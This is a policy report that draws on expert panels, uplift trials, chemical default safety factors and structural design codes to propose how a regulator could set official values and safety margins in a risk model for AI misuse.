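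The best-known test of the two rules is a 2017 reanalysis of 33 professional studies by Abigail Colson and Cooke. When they scored each panel on the same questions they had used to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 studies. In a fairer test, they set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored the panel on the rest. Performance weights then did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies accuracy by informativeness. Equal weights did better on accuracy alone, so the advantage of performance weights came from their much narrower ranges. This is a mixed result for a safety regulator, which may care more about whether the range contains the true value. Hanea and colleagues knew of no well-powered experiment that compared the complete protocols with each other.

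For AI, finding calibration questions is the harder problem. They should resemble the questions used to set the official values, because someone who can recall last year's ransomware payments may have no special insight into how much AI helps a ransomware gang. Experiments on people using AI supply a few suitable questions, and forecasters have already answered some of them.

### How US nuclear regulators use a panel

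American nuclear regulators had a similar problem with earthquakes. Strong earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, so estimates of how hard the ground might shake under a reactor there depend heavily on judgement. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the electricity industry's research institute each ran a large study and reached very different figures for the same sites. One specialist's model of ground shaking had sharply raised Livermore's average. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and the industry institute then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Official practice still follows the procedure in the committee's 1997 report.

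The panel in a SSHAC study must represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the views that informed specialists would hold if they had all studied the same evidence. The study doesn't look for consensus or for the best specialist. Participants have separate roles. Resource experts supply data, and proponents argue for a particular theory. Evaluators must set aside their own theories, question the proponents and assign weights to the alternatives, with written reasons. In the more demanding versions, this happens over a series of workshops, and a review panel follows the work from the start and checks both the science and the procedure.

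A model produced this way can serve a whole industry. In 2012, a team working under this procedure finished a model of earthquake sources for the central and eastern United States, and reactor operators there used it when the NRC told them to reassess their sites after the Fukushima disaster. Each operator added facts about its own site, much as AI developers would add their test scores.

A SSHAC team would have kept the views of both groups on the malware panel as alternative branches of the model, each with a weight and a stated reason, and carried both through to the final estimate. It would not have scored anyone on calibration questions. This approach suits a field where specialists disagree about what a test score means, but it relies on the evaluators' impartiality, which is hard to check from outside. It is also slow, since the 2012 earthquake model took more than three years and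 a new AI system can make a benchmark obsolete in less time.

### Many narrow questions or one direct question

A public body can ask the panel about each step of an attack and use the formula to calculate the total, or it can ask the panel for the total directly. Murray and colleagues prefer asking about each step. A specialist can reason about one step without holding the whole attack in mind, and benchmarks tend to test narrow skills that match single steps. The results also show which step contributes most to the harm, so the public body knows where better evidence or safeguards would help.

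They concede that narrow questions have drawbacks. Someone who is asked whether a state's hackers would get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often such hackers succeed. If the modeller asks about specific methods instead, the estimate leaves out any method that isn't on the list. Specialists may also have different methods in mind when they answer the separate questions, and the combined figures may then describe no real attack.

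A deeper objection is that specialists who agree about every step but disagree about the total must disagree about the formula, which the modellers chose. A specialist who estimates the total can allow for how attackers and defenders react to each other, which Murray and colleagues' formula leaves out. But people who answer a broad question may each imagine a different future without noticing. With narrow questions, they can at least see what they disagree about.

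Halstead and Righetti used both approaches on the same problem. They asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write an "elite exploit" within three months of full-time work. An elite exploit is a program that breaks into widely used software without any action by the victim and gains extensive control. Eight cybersecurity specialists and thirteen superforecasters answered in mid-2025. In a second round at the turn of the year, thirteen superforecasters but only four specialists answered.

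For the narrow version, respondents considered five classes of attacker, from amateurs to leading states. They estimated the chance that each class could launch a destructive worm and the chance that at least one member would want to. Multiplying the two gives a probability of attack for each class. The researchers combined these into the chance of at least one attack, using the same rule as for independent routes into a network, and multiplied that by the damage per attack. They supplied the damage estimate themselves, $1 billion to $150 billion, because damage depends more on economics than on cybersecurity. On this model, the AI capability adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage.

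Asked directly for the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, the median specialist gave 41% with the AI capability, 3.5 times the figure without it. The median superforecaster gave 15%, three times the figure without it. These answers fit reasonably well with the narrow model. For total annual damage, however, the median specialist estimated about $15 billion without the capability and $67 billion with it, and the median superforecaster estimated $10 billion and $33 billion. Major worms had cost only about $1 billion a year on average since 2009, and Halstead and Righetti call the no-AI totals implausible.

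The way respondents built those totals helps explain why. They gave a probability to each range of damage, and the median superforecaster put 0.1% on damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That answer alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the yearly average, which equals or exceeds the entire historical figure. The total therefore depends heavily on whether respondents choose one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, and few people can tell those chances apart.

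The groups broadly agreed on the total risk, but their narrow answers also showed that they disagreed about where it came from, particularly how willing states would be to attack and how capable mid-level criminals are. The public body needs to know where the risk comes from to set exposure factors, because an identity check that stops an amateur may not stop a state. Narrow questions therefore look like the better basis for an official model. The public body could also ask the same panel for the probability of one clearly defined disaster. If the panel's answer is far from the formula's result, the public body has reason to re-examine the formula.

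### What trials with people can add

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters directly about epidemics. The median specialist put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting laboratory work. In a separate scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models closed and protected against misuse, and DNA suppliers had to screen their customers and orders.

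A regulator could turn the first result into an official value. Raising the annual probability of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people by 1.2 percentage points adds 1,200 expected deaths a year, and more if such epidemics usually kill more than 100,000. Most participants expected AI to reach that test score only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. This timing error matters less for an official model, because developers measure capability and the panel only has to judge what a score implies.

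The risk implied by the score also changed between surveys. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes another survey by the institute, of 77 people, after o3 had reached the score. Their median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. If a regulator had adopted the earlier conversion, its official figure would have been five times the new panel's. The two panels may have differed, or people may have taken the test less seriously once an AI system had passed it and no epidemic followed.

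An uplift trial gives the panel firmer evidence. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare how many succeed. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) recommends a third arm in which the AI works alone, to show what the human contributes. When a task is too dangerous to test, researchers have to substitute a safe one that requires similar skills.

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran such a trial in summer 2025. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to rebuilding a virus. Everyone had the internet, and half also had AI models, some without their biosecurity safeguards. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus widely used in gene therapy. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically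 significant.

Those percentages amount to about four people against five. By a standard calculation, numbers this small are compatible with anything from a large fall in success to nearly a threefold rise. The trial therefore makes a fivefold uplift unlikely but can't rule out a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a regulator, while Anterola and her co-authors suggest a doubling as the level for a biological trigger.

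Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 forecasters to predict the result. The median forecast was 27% success with AI and 12% without. Superforecasters came closest, with 16% and 8%, while virologists were furthest off, with 40% and 30%. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but Cooke's method needs calibration questions like these. Weighting by accuracy would have lowered the official risk estimate. The fifteen most accurate forecasters gave a median chance of a major outbreak of 0.18%, against 0.3% for the whole sample. After everyone had seen the results, these medians fell to 0.10% and 0.2%.

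The forecasters also said that if 25% of people in a future trial succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would therefore roughly double the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker faces other obstacles too. A public body could use answers like these to convert a trial result into an uplift value.

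But trials fall behind the technology. A large one takes months to plan, run and analyse, and developers release new models in the meantime. By December 2026, the models in the Active Site trial were more than a year old. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from cheaper benchmark scores between trials:

predicted uplift = weight 1 × score on benchmark 1 + weight 2 × score on benchmark 2 + …

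Earlier trials would supply the weights. Researchers would run a new trial as an occasional check, or when the prediction crossed a preset limit. This is sensible but needs results from many models on comparable tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues report that existing studies often have too few participants or no control group, and that companies use methods too different to compare. The formula would also be least reliable for a new system whose scores lie beyond those of any model in the earlier trials.

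### Asking language models instead

Language models could answer far more questions than a human panel. In Murray and colleagues' cyber study, one model played five specialists, including the leader of a team that tests companies' defences by attacking them. Each simulated specialist analysed the benchmark task, gave an estimate, and checked it for over- or underconfidence. The researchers then averaged the five estimates.

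The estimates passed several checks. They rose with the difficulty of the benchmark task and moved in the right direction when the researchers changed the attacker's skill or the target's defences. Estimates based on two hacking benchmarks differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. But consistent estimates can still be wrong, and in the ransomware comparison their total harm figures were far below the human panel's. The simulated specialists also put less weight on success at hacking puzzles, as did one of the two human groups in an earlier comparison, so the estimates may reflect only one side of a real dispute.

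Five characters played by one model share its training and its mistakes, so averaging their estimates does not have the benefit of averaging those of five independent people. A regulator would also have a conflict of interest to manage if the model came from a company it regulates. Newer models may estimate better than those of 2025, and a public body could test this by giving them the same calibration questions as the human panel. Until that is tested, models look more useful for finding weak arguments and flagging values that need a human panel than for setting official values.

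### Who sits on the panel, and which number counts

Hanea and colleagues report that five to twelve people are usually enough for a fairly stable average, and that qualifications and colleagues' recommendations do not predict good judgement. They advise recruiting people with varied knowledge and backgrounds, and a few extra in case some drop out. Few suitable people are available in AI. The worm report's acknowledgements include three named participants in the malware workshop and one of the workshop paper's authors. Halstead and Righetti recruited specialists who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts. Because such studies draw on a small pool of people, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears.

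Developers' employees know the systems best but have a financial interest in low estimates. Researchers whose funding depends on concern about AI may have the opposite interest. With SSHAC's separate roles, both groups can supply evidence and argue their case, while people with neither interest assign the weights. The public body should publish members' interests and explain any exclusions.

Secrecy makes this harder, because a panel may need intelligence about attackers, and a detailed account of which step most often defeats a biological attack could help someone plan one. Murray and colleagues published each malware estimate and its reasons anonymously, so outsiders can examine the disagreement. For biology, a public body might publish the final values and the spread of opinion but show the reasons only to independent reviewers with security clearance. Developers would then have to accept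 some values they couldn't fully challenge.

The last step is to combine the panel's answers into one official value. When a panel splits into two camps, the median can depend on who attends. For the fourth malware task, the final answers were 60%, 55%, 60%, 33% and 33%, which give a mean of 48% and a median of 55%. If another sceptic who answered 33% had replaced one of the members who said 60%, the mean would have fallen to 43%, but the median would have dropped to 33%.

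The mean also fits the basic equation better, because expected harm is an average. When a few outcomes are much worse than the rest, the median largely ignores how bad they are. But one extreme answer can dominate the mean, as it did in the Livermore earthquake study. The NRC's 1997 guidance for new reactors based the earthquake standard on the median hazard, and its 2007 guidance switched to the mean.

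A cautious regulator might prefer a high percentile, such as the 95th, but should apply it only once, to the final estimate. Suppose a model multiplies three independent inputs whose logarithms are normally distributed, each with a 95th percentile three times its median. Using the 95th percentile for every input gives 27 times the median estimate, but the true 95th percentile of the product is only 6.7 times the median. The public body must also state which uncertainty the percentile covers. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of forecasters gave outbreak risks from 0.005% to 1%. This 200-fold range reflects disagreement between forecasters and leaves out each forecaster's own uncertainty. The public body should fix these rules before the panel meets, so that nobody can choose the statistic after seeing which developers it would affect.

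## Fixed default values where evidence is missing: chemical risk assessment

A public body cannot convene an expert panel every time a developer leaves a gap in its evidence. Chemical regulators have dealt with this problem since the 1950s by fixing a number in advance for each common gap. For example, if a company has tested a substance on rats but nobody has studied its effect on people, the regulator takes the dose that left the rats unharmed and divides it by 10. The 10 is a default value that applies until someone produces good enough evidence for a different number.

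### The reference dose

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses defaults like this to set a reference dose, the daily amount of a chemical that a person can probably take in for a lifetime without appreciable risk. The method is for harms other than cancer, where EPA assumes that the body can cope with small amounts. Under the procedure in EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993), assessors start from the highest dose at which test animals showed no harmful effect. They then divide it by an uncertainty factor for each gap between that experiment and a lifetime of human exposure:

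reference dose = highest dose without observed harm ÷ (factor 1 × factor 2 × …)

| Gap in the evidence | Standard factor |
|---|---|
| The data come from animals | 10 |
| Some people are more sensitive than others | 10 |
| The study was too short to show lifelong effects | 10 |
| Even the lowest dose tested caused harm | 10 |

Suppose rats show no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day in a lifetime study. Regulators divide that dose by 10 to extrapolate from animals to humans and by another 10 to allow for differences between people, which gives a limit of 0.5 milligrams. If the study lasted only three months, they divide by 10 again, and the limit falls to 0.05 milligrams. The company can raise the limit back to 0.5 milligrams by paying for the lifetime study, provided the rats still show no harm at the same dose. EPA noted in 1993 that an extra factor for incomplete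 data could be an incentive to produce the data.

A company can also replace part of a factor. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, describe how the toxicologist Andrew Renwick divided each 10 into two parts in the early 1990s. One part covers how much of the chemical reaches the tissues and how long it stays there. The other covers how strongly the tissues react to it. In the version that the International Programme on Chemical Safety adopted in 1994, the animal-to-human 10 consists of 4.0 for the first part and 2.5 for the second. If measurements show that human tissues receive only 1.5 times as much of the chemical as rat tissues do, 1.5 replaces the 4.0 and the limit rises:

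50 ÷ (1.5 × 2.5 × 10) = 1.3 milligrams per kilogram per day

The factor of 2.5 stays because nobody has measured how the tissues react. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009), a review of EPA's methods, describes a real case in which EPA used data on how quickly the kidneys of pregnant rats and pregnant women remove boron to reduce the combined factor from 100 to 66.

### Why regulators fix the values in advance

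The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, made the case for defaults in a 1983 report known as the Red Book. The report's chapter *Inference Guidelines for Risk Assessment* defines a default as the option that seems "the best choice in the absence of data to the contrary".

The same questions come up with almost every chemical, such as whether a benign tumour in a mouse is evidence of a cancer risk in people. If officials answer them case by case, they can pick the answer that supports the decision they already want, and companies can bargain over each one. Even honest officials will reach different answers. EPA has acknowledged that scientists in different parts of the agency sometimes chose different factors for the same chemical and arrived at different safe doses, which led to charges of "tampering with the science".

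Deciding scientific questions afresh in each case is also slow. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, completed only seven rule-making proceedings in nine years. It attributed much of the delay to arguing the same scientific questions in each one, and then again in court. In 1980 it tried to settle these questions with a binding regulation. A company that wanted OSHA to disregard benign tumours, for instance, had to supply at least two lifetime studies in each of two mammal species, and show that the tumours were of a kind that doesn't turn malignant. The regulation took three years to prepare, and its record ran to more than 250,000 pages. By 1983 OSHA had not used it in a single published assessment, and the agency's new leadership was reconsidering it.

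*Recommendations*, the last chapter of the National Academies' Red Book, favors a less rigid legal form in which agencies adopt defaults as an established procedure. An agency would have to follow the procedure until it formally changed it, but a company could still argue that a default is wrong or doesn't fit its chemical. An independent panel of scientists would check that any departure from a default had scientific grounds.

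An official risk model for AI could copy part of this approach. A developer should be able to show that a default doesn't fit its own system, for example because its safeguards work better than the default assumes. But the regulator should change its assumptions about criminals only for the whole industry at once.

### How much evidence should displace a default

*Default and Inference Options*, a paper from the think tank Resources for the Future, gives an organisational reason for a high standard of proof. Senior officials delegate routine decisions to specialist staff, who may not decide as their superiors would. According to the paper, defaults limit that risk only if they are "hard", meaning that staff need strong evidence to depart from them.

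By 2005 EPA's policy had shifted to examining all the relevant data first and using a default only if the data proved unusable. The National Research Council committee that reviewed this policy in 2009 saw practical problems. For some chemicals, EPA might have to work through thousands of papers and show, each time it used a default, that they didn't justify a different assumption. One committee member added that most of the common defaults already rest on a great deal of data, so replacing one rarely means simply choosing evidence over assumption.

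The committee recommended that EPA depart from a default only when the alternative is "clearly superior". If the alternative is about as plausible, EPA should keep the default and report the other estimate beside it. The committee also wanted written criteria for each type of departure. EPA already had these in a few cases, including for chemicals that cause kidney tumours in male rats by making a particular protein build up in the kidney. Humans don't produce this protein, so these tumours are a poor guide to human risk. An outsider can check each of EPA's criteria for disregarding them. Someone has to show that droplets in the kidney cells have increased in number and size, that the droplets contain the protein, and that the rest of the known sequence of damage is present. EPA also needs studies of mice and female rats to confirm that only male rats get the tumours.

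A regulator with written criteria for departing from a default may still depart from it often. In 1996 Congress required an extra factor of 10 in pesticide limits to protect children, unless EPA had enough evidence for a different value. In 48 of the 59 cases in one review, EPA found the extra factor unnecessary. The default may have worked as intended by prompting companies to produce good data, or the standard for departing from it may have been too low. The count doesn't show which. The committee found some of EPA's criteria for this decision specific and others vague.

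### Hazards that count as zero

Risk assessments also contain unwritten assumptions, which the National Research Council calls missing defaults. For example, when modellers know nothing about how two quantities are related, they commonly treat them as independent, which assumes that the correlation is exactly zero. Murray's group does this in its cybercrime models by leaving out the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success.

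The committee was particularly worried about untested chemicals. With few exceptions, EPA's programmes for air, drinking water and hazardous waste treated a chemical without adequate studies as though it posed no risk worth regulating. In 2009 the vast majority of chemicals in production lacked at least one of the official toxicity values.

The rules on uncertainty factors can discourage testing. EPA's *A Review of the Reference Dose and Reference Concentration Processes* (2002) recommended a ceiling of 3,000 on the combined factor, and advised that a chemical with uncertainty in more than four areas probably has too little data for any reference dose. So a chemical with three gaps gets a strict limit, while a chemical with five may get none. A company whose chemical has five gaps has a reason not to run the first few tests, because the results could bring its product under regulation.

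As a remedy, the committee proposed that EPA start from the range of toxicity found among tested chemicals and allow for some chance that the new chemical is harmless. EPA would then narrow the range using the chemical's structure and cheap short-term tests. The estimates might be too high, because scientists tend to run long-term tests on chemicals they already suspect are toxic. The committee expected the full system to need 10 to 20 years of work.

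### Whether the factors of 10 are large enough

Two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the original factor of 100 in 1954, and EPA has called the choice "rather arbitrary". Martin and colleagues report that regulators at first meant it to cover interactions between chemicals in food as well. Regulators dropped that purpose by the early 1980s but kept the number. Renwick tentatively derived total factors ranging from 1.2 to 7,500 from data on a few medicines and sweeteners. He chose component factors that multiply to 100 so that his scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

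Later evidence is mixed. Risk estimates from animals have generally agreed with those from studies of people, according to the National Research Council, though in several cases they were not cautious enough for the human population as a whole. EPA accepts that the factor of 10 for human variability may be too small where genetic differences make some people far more sensitive than others. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely and can lead to health-protective actions* (2022) proposes raising it to at least 42, which would cut the limit in the lifetime rat study from 0.5 to 0.12 milligrams. Toxicologists often accept a risk of one extra case in 100,000 to one in a million, but Martin and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the limits achieve this.

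A small study can easily miss a harmful effect, so it tends to produce a higher "no-harm" starting dose than a large one. Some of these doses have been associated with effects as large as 25%. A company can therefore get a looser limit from a worse experiment. Many toxicologists now prefer a benchmark dose, a cautious lower estimate of the dose that causes a preset amount of harm. A better study narrows the uncertainty, which usually raises this estimate, so the company gets a looser limit for doing the extra work.

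Some critics make the opposite complaint, that multiplying several cautious factors produces an absurdly cautious total. The arithmetic supports them if each factor of 10 is close to a worst case, for the same reason that a risk model shouldn't use the 95th percentile for every input. Suppose each difference has the same kind of distribution as in that example, but with a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of 10. Dividing by 100 is then about four times stricter than needed to cover the 95th percentile of the combined differences, and dividing by 1,000 is more than 18 times stricter.

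Martin and colleagues reject the premise that each 10 is a worst case. Renwick regarded the tens only as adequate for ordinary cases. If 10 were only the median of each difference, 100 would be too small for half of all chemicals. Whether 100 is cautious enough depends on what each 10 represents, which the scientists who chose it never specified. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the EU's food safety agency, describes a method the International Programme on Chemical Safety has since developed for calculating how cautious the defaults are. Structural engineers go further and calibrate their factors to a chosen probability of failure.

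The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, leaves the calculation to the company, and the European Chemicals Agency supplies default factors. For a rat study these are 4 for the difference in body size, 2.5 for other differences between rats and people, and 10 for differences among the general public (5 among workers). Using a three-month study instead of a lifetime one adds a factor of 2. For the three-month study above, these factors give 50 ÷ (4 × 2.5 × 10 × 2), or 0.25 milligrams, which is five times the American figure entirely because the factor for study length is smaller. A default is partly a policy choice, so an AI regulator should expect to defend its own defaults partly on policy grounds.

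### When the agency's own evidence contradicts the default

Chlorine kills germs in drinking water but leaves small amounts of chloroform behind. EPA assumes by default that no dose of a cancer-causing chemical is entirely safe, and it normally sets its health goal for such chemicals in drinking water at zero. While preparing a 1998 rule, EPA concluded that chloroform was an exception and posed no cancer risk below some threshold. It kept the goal at zero anyway, and industry groups sued.

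In *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2000), a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the goal as arbitrary and beyond EPA's authority, as Water & Wastes Digest's *Court Overrules U.S. EPA's Standard Setting Procedure* reports. In a notice later that year, EPA recorded the court's finding that the agency had not used the best available, peer-reviewed science, which the Safe Drinking Water Act requires.

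The same court, the D.C. Circuit (2003), later heard a similar complaint that EPA had relied on outdated science in its limits on radioactive substances in drinking water. This time EPA won, because it had checked the limits against the most recent federal guidance on radiation, according to a letter from the U.S. Department of Justice.

Both rulings depend on the wording of one American statute, but the distinction between them makes sense for other regulators. A regulator can keep a default while evidence is missing or disputed, but the default is much harder to defend once the regulator itself has concluded that it is wrong. An AI regulator that runs its own tests will sometimes reach such conclusions, and it needs a way to act on them faster than EPA, which has taken decades over some assessments.

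### A default for every unverified AI input

The equivalent rule in an official AI risk model is to give any unverified input a protective value. If a developer hasn't tested its system's hacking ability, the model uses a high score. If the developer hasn't shown that its safeguards work, the exposure factor is 1, as though anyone could use the system freely.

In this invented example, a system would add $20 billion of harm a year under open public access, and the limit is $1 billion. The developer says its identity checks cut exposure to 20%, and its filters cut what remains to 20% again.

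| Safeguards verified | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | $20 billion |
| Identity checks only | 0.2 | $4 billion |
| Both | 0.04 | $0.8 billion |

The developer has a strong reason to pay for both tests, and the public body never has to prove that a safeguard fails. Multiplying the two figures assumes that people who get past the identity checks are no better than others at getting past the filters. The public body should record that assumption too, and may want a more cautious one.

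The default has to be worse than almost any real result. Suppose ten systems would score 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% on a test of dangerous capabilities. With a default of 50%, the developers of the five most capable systems would do better by not testing, and the most dangerous system's score would be understated the most. With a default of 100%, no developer would gain by not testing, but small developers whose systems are plainly weak would be treated harshly. The public body could exempt them with a training-computation threshold like the one in the EU AI Act. Alternatively, it could borrow the idea for untested chemicals and base the default on the highest scores among tested systems of similar size.

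The compounding objection is correct that several protective defaults together will overstate the risk. The overstatement matters less where the developer can remove it by taking a measurement. The developer cannot do this for the official uplift and harm values, so those should be central estimates.

Weak tests should earn less credit than strong ones. If an AI system fails all 10 attempts at a simulated attack, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 100 attempts with no successes, that upper limit falls to 3%. If the risk model uses these upper limits instead of the raw score, a developer benefits from testing more, whereas using the "no-harm" dose can reward a company for testing less.

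The developer should carry the burden of proof for replacing a default, and the public body should publish in advance what evidence will be enough. For filters, the standard might require independent testers to spend a minimum number of hours attacking the version customers use, and to repeat the tests after any major change. It should also require every result, because a developer that can choose which results to submit will pick those that lower its risk figure. A published standard would let outside groups check the public body's decisions. When EPA accepted the boron data, environmental groups feared that the agency would in future set aside a safety factor on the strength of a "scrap of evidence".

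## Building the safety margin into the formula: structural design codes

An engineer designing an office floor looks up a few multipliers and applies them, without calculating the probability that the floor will collapse. A code committee has already done that calculation for typical beams and columns and used the results to set the multipliers. Toxicologists use similar numbers, but the scientists who chose their factors of 10 never tied them to a probability of harm. Like a code committee, a public body could run the full AI risk model once, with all the uncertain ranges, and give developers simple factors to apply to their test scores.

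### The check an engineer performs

The Eurocodes are the European standards for structural design. BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002), the British edition of the first Eurocode, bases design on limit states. A limit state is a condition beyond which a structure no longer meets a requirement. A structure passes the limit state for collapse when the load on some part exceeds that part's resistance, which is the load it can carry.

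Nobody knows either quantity exactly, so the engineer starts from unfavourable estimates called characteristic values. For the strength of a material, this is usually the value that only 5% of samples fall below. For snow or wind, it is the load that the weather has a 2% chance of exceeding in any one year. The engineer then applies a partial factor to each side:

characteristic resistance ÷ resistance factor ≥ characteristic load × load factor

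Each partial factor covers part of the uncertainty. Older codes covered all of it, including plain ignorance, with a single safety coefficient, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Eurocodes reliability basics*. Separate factors let a committee set a smaller margin for a well-understood material than for a variable one. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) gives values from the current codes. Engineers divide the strength of concrete by 1.5 but that of reinforcing steel by only 1.15. They multiply permanent loads, such as the building's own weight, by 1.35, and loads from wind, snow and occupants by 1.5.

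### The reliability index

To choose the factors, a committee needs a measure of how safe a design is. The usual one is the reliability index, written β (beta). If resistance and load are independent and both follow a normal distribution, then

β = (mean resistance − mean load) ÷ √(standard deviation of resistance² + standard deviation of load²)

The top line is the average safety margin, and the bottom line is the standard deviation of that margin. A β of 3 means that the structure fails only if the margin falls three standard deviations below its average. The normal distribution converts β into a probability of failure. The Eurocode sets higher targets where a collapse would do more damage:

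| Type of structure | Target β over 50 years | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Farm buildings that people rarely enter | 3.3 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Homes and offices | 3.8 | about 1 in 14,000 |
| Grandstands and concert halls | 4.3 | about 1 in 120,000 |

The middle target is the standard one and is equivalent to about 7 failures in 100,000. It applies to a single structural member, such as a beam, rather than the whole building. The targets depend on cost as well as consequences. Strengthening an existing building usually costs more than making a new one stronger, so *Target Reliability*, guidance from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), recommends lower targets for existing structures.

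In this invented example, a beam has a mean resistance of 500 and a standard deviation of 50. The largest load it will face in 50 years has a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 40.

β = (500 − 250) ÷ √(50² + 40²) = 250 ÷ 64 = 3.9

The beam meets the target of 3.8, with a failure probability of about 5 in 100,000. To get partial factors from the same figures, the committee finds a "design value" for each side, a resistance so low and a load so high that either is very unlikely. The Eurocode's standard method sets the design resistance at 0.8 × 3.8 standard deviations below the mean, or about 348, and the design load at 0.7 × 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, or about 356. Each factor is the ratio between the design value and a characteristic value. If the committee uses the 5th percentile of resistance (418) and the 95th percentile of load (316) as characteristic values, the factors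 are 418/348 = 1.20 for resistance and 356/316 = 1.13 for load.

An engineer using only these factors would reject the beam, because 348 is less than 356, and would make it about 2% stronger, even though it passes the full calculation. The 0.8 and 0.7 are rounded values that have to work for many combinations of load and material, so they are slightly too conservative for this one. The engineer uses a little more material but avoids doing a probability calculation for every beam.

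Now suppose the committee has misjudged the load, and its standard deviation is really 60. The means haven't changed, but β falls to 3.2:

β = 250 ÷ √(50² + 60²) = 250 ÷ 78 = 3.2

The failure probability rises to about 7 in 10,000, roughly fourteen times as high. To get back to 3.8, the beam would need a mean resistance of about 547. The engineer has no way to notice the error, because it is in the official factor and affects every beam designed with it.

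The method therefore depends on knowing the scatter of both quantities, and on that scatter being the same in the engineer's cases as in those the committee studied. BSI allows the statistical methods for test results only where there are enough observations and they come from a sufficiently homogeneous population. Smaller samples lead to a lower characteristic strength. If tests on a new product give a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 50, and the scatter is not known from earlier work, the characteristic strength is 332 after three tests, 404 after ten and 418 after a very large number.

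### How close real factors come to the target

A committee calibrates its factors on a large set of typical designs. It calculates β for each design that just passes the check, then adjusts the factors to make this sum as small as possible:

sum over designs of [weight × (β − target β)²]

Köhler and colleagues applied the current factors to 810 design cases in steel, concrete, timber, masonry and other materials. With the simplest of the three formulas that countries may choose for combining loads, the average β, weighted by how common each type of design is, was 3.74. This is close to the target, but individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5. Taken literally, those values correspond to 1 failure in 120 and 1 in 290,000 among designs that all just satisfy the same code.

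Much of this spread comes from using one factor of 1.5 for wind, snow and occupants, although their uncertainties differ. With separate factors, the best fit was 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for occupants, and the factor for permanent loads fell from 1.35 to 1.19. This reduced the standard deviation of β from 0.46 to 0.24. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (2025) reports that average reliability is above the target, but that the scatter is large and a non-negligible share of designs fall short.

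An AI regulator would face the same choice. A single margin for all threat pathways would be easy to apply, but it would be too strict for some and too loose for others, and the average across pathways would not show this.

### The same check for an AI system

Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, already commit to including a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for capability gains after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, and safeguards that attackers get around. The code sets no figure, so each company chooses its own margin and must describe it to the AI Office.

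With an official model, the public body would choose. A test score plays the part of the load, since higher is worse, and the score at which the model reaches the harm limit plays the part of the resistance. Failure means that a system passes the check although its true added harm is above the limit. The check becomes:

score × noise factor × elicitation factor ≤ score limit ÷ uplift factor

The noise factor allows for chance variation between test runs, and the elicitation factor allows for tests that don't bring out a model's full capability. The uplift factor allows for attackers who may gain more from a model with a given score than the official conversion implies. The public body can calculate the uplift factor by solving the risk model backwards twice, once with the central uplift value and once with a pessimistic one. The published uplift values stay central, so the margin is counted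 only once.

Suppose the limit is a score of 60% with central uplift and 40% with pessimistic uplift. The uplift factor is 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. A developer reports a score of 25%, and the public body has set the noise factor at 1.12 and the elicitation factor at 1.4. The adjusted score is 25% × 1.12 × 1.4, or 39%, which is just under the 40% limit, so the system passes.

A plain multiplier works badly at the ends of the scale. It would turn a score of 70% into 110%, and it leaves a score of zero at zero, however few attempts the developer made. The public body could apply the factors to the odds of success instead, which keeps the result below 100%. If a system never succeeds, the body could use the upper confidence limit on its success rate instead of zero.

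### Which of these scatters anyone has measured

Test noise is the best-understood source of uncertainty. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran AI agents ten times each on 500 software repair tasks, making 60,000 attempts in total. The highest and lowest scores from an identical set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation never exceeded 1.8 points. The example's noise factor of 1.12 is based on that 1.8-point maximum. A margin of 1.64 standard deviations, enough to cover 95% of runs, adds about 3 points, or 12%, to a score of 25%.

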